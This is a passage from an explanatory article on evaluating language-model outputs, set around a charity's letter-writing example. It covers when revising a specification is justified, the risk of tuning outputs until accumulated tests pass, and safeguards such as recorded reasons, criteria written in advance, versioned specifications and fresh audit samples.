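One way to judge a change to the problem statement is to ask whether its reason would convince someone who hadn't seen the output. "Volunteers can visit only 30 homes a week" would convince them, but "The model keeps producing averages" wouldn't. In the proper-noun case, accepting a few stray words is reasonable if a person will read the list and ignore them, but not if software will create a web page for every item.

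Sometimes the output shows that an aim can't be met, as the meter data did for families who heat with gas. The charity can then honestly narrow the aim if it records what it gave up.

### Fitting the output to the findings

The opposite danger is to turn every finding into a test and then revise the output until it passes them all. In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026), a proposal based on experience in companies, each quality problem becomes a new test case, and a system typically goes through three to five rounds of refinement. This is a good way to stop old faults from returning, but as the tests accumulate, passing them provides less information about faults that nobody has found yet.

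Suppose the charity finds 12 faulty letters in its sample of 200 and adjusts the model's instructions until all 200 are correct. A fresh sample of 200 from the new version might still contain 7 faulty letters. The real improvement would then be from 6% to about 3.5%, not to zero, and with samples of this size even that could be due to chance.

### Which safeguards are worth the trouble?

Recording the reason for each change is the easiest safeguard. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI judges, includes questions about whether developers changed the evaluation criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided when to stop. A record helps outsiders spot a standard that was loosened to suit the model, though people can still invent a respectable reason afterwards.

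A stronger protection, which Szymanski and colleagues recommend, is to have experts write their criteria before they see any output. The criteria can still change afterward. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) objects that many tools for auditing AI graders require all the criteria in advance, even though users discover some only by reading outputs. Keeping the first version at least makes it clear which criteria came later.

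Keeping every version of the specification also makes scores comparable. If a reviewer grades the first 50 answers under "all proper nouns" and the next 50 under "most", the pass rate can rise without any improvement in the answers, so the reviewer has to regrade the first 50. DeepFact also kept versions of its revisable labels. Versions don't show whether a reviewer has become more lenient under the same wording, but a few repeated items, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, can.

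Fresh audit samples take the most work, because someone has to read new outputs after every major revision, but they are the only one of these safeguards that can reveal a fault nobody has written a test for. A team that can't maintain all the safeguards should probably prioritize audit samples and still keep the reasons and versions, since that takes almost no work. The evidence for this ranking is indirect. Gren and Dobslaw give no error rates for their process, and none of these studies compared the safeguards with one another.

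Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions, much as new cases do in court. But a team still has to release something, and it can reasonably stop revising the specification when a fresh sample, large enough for the risk involved, contains no fault that would change it. The team should start revising again if the model changes or the requester starts using the output for something else.
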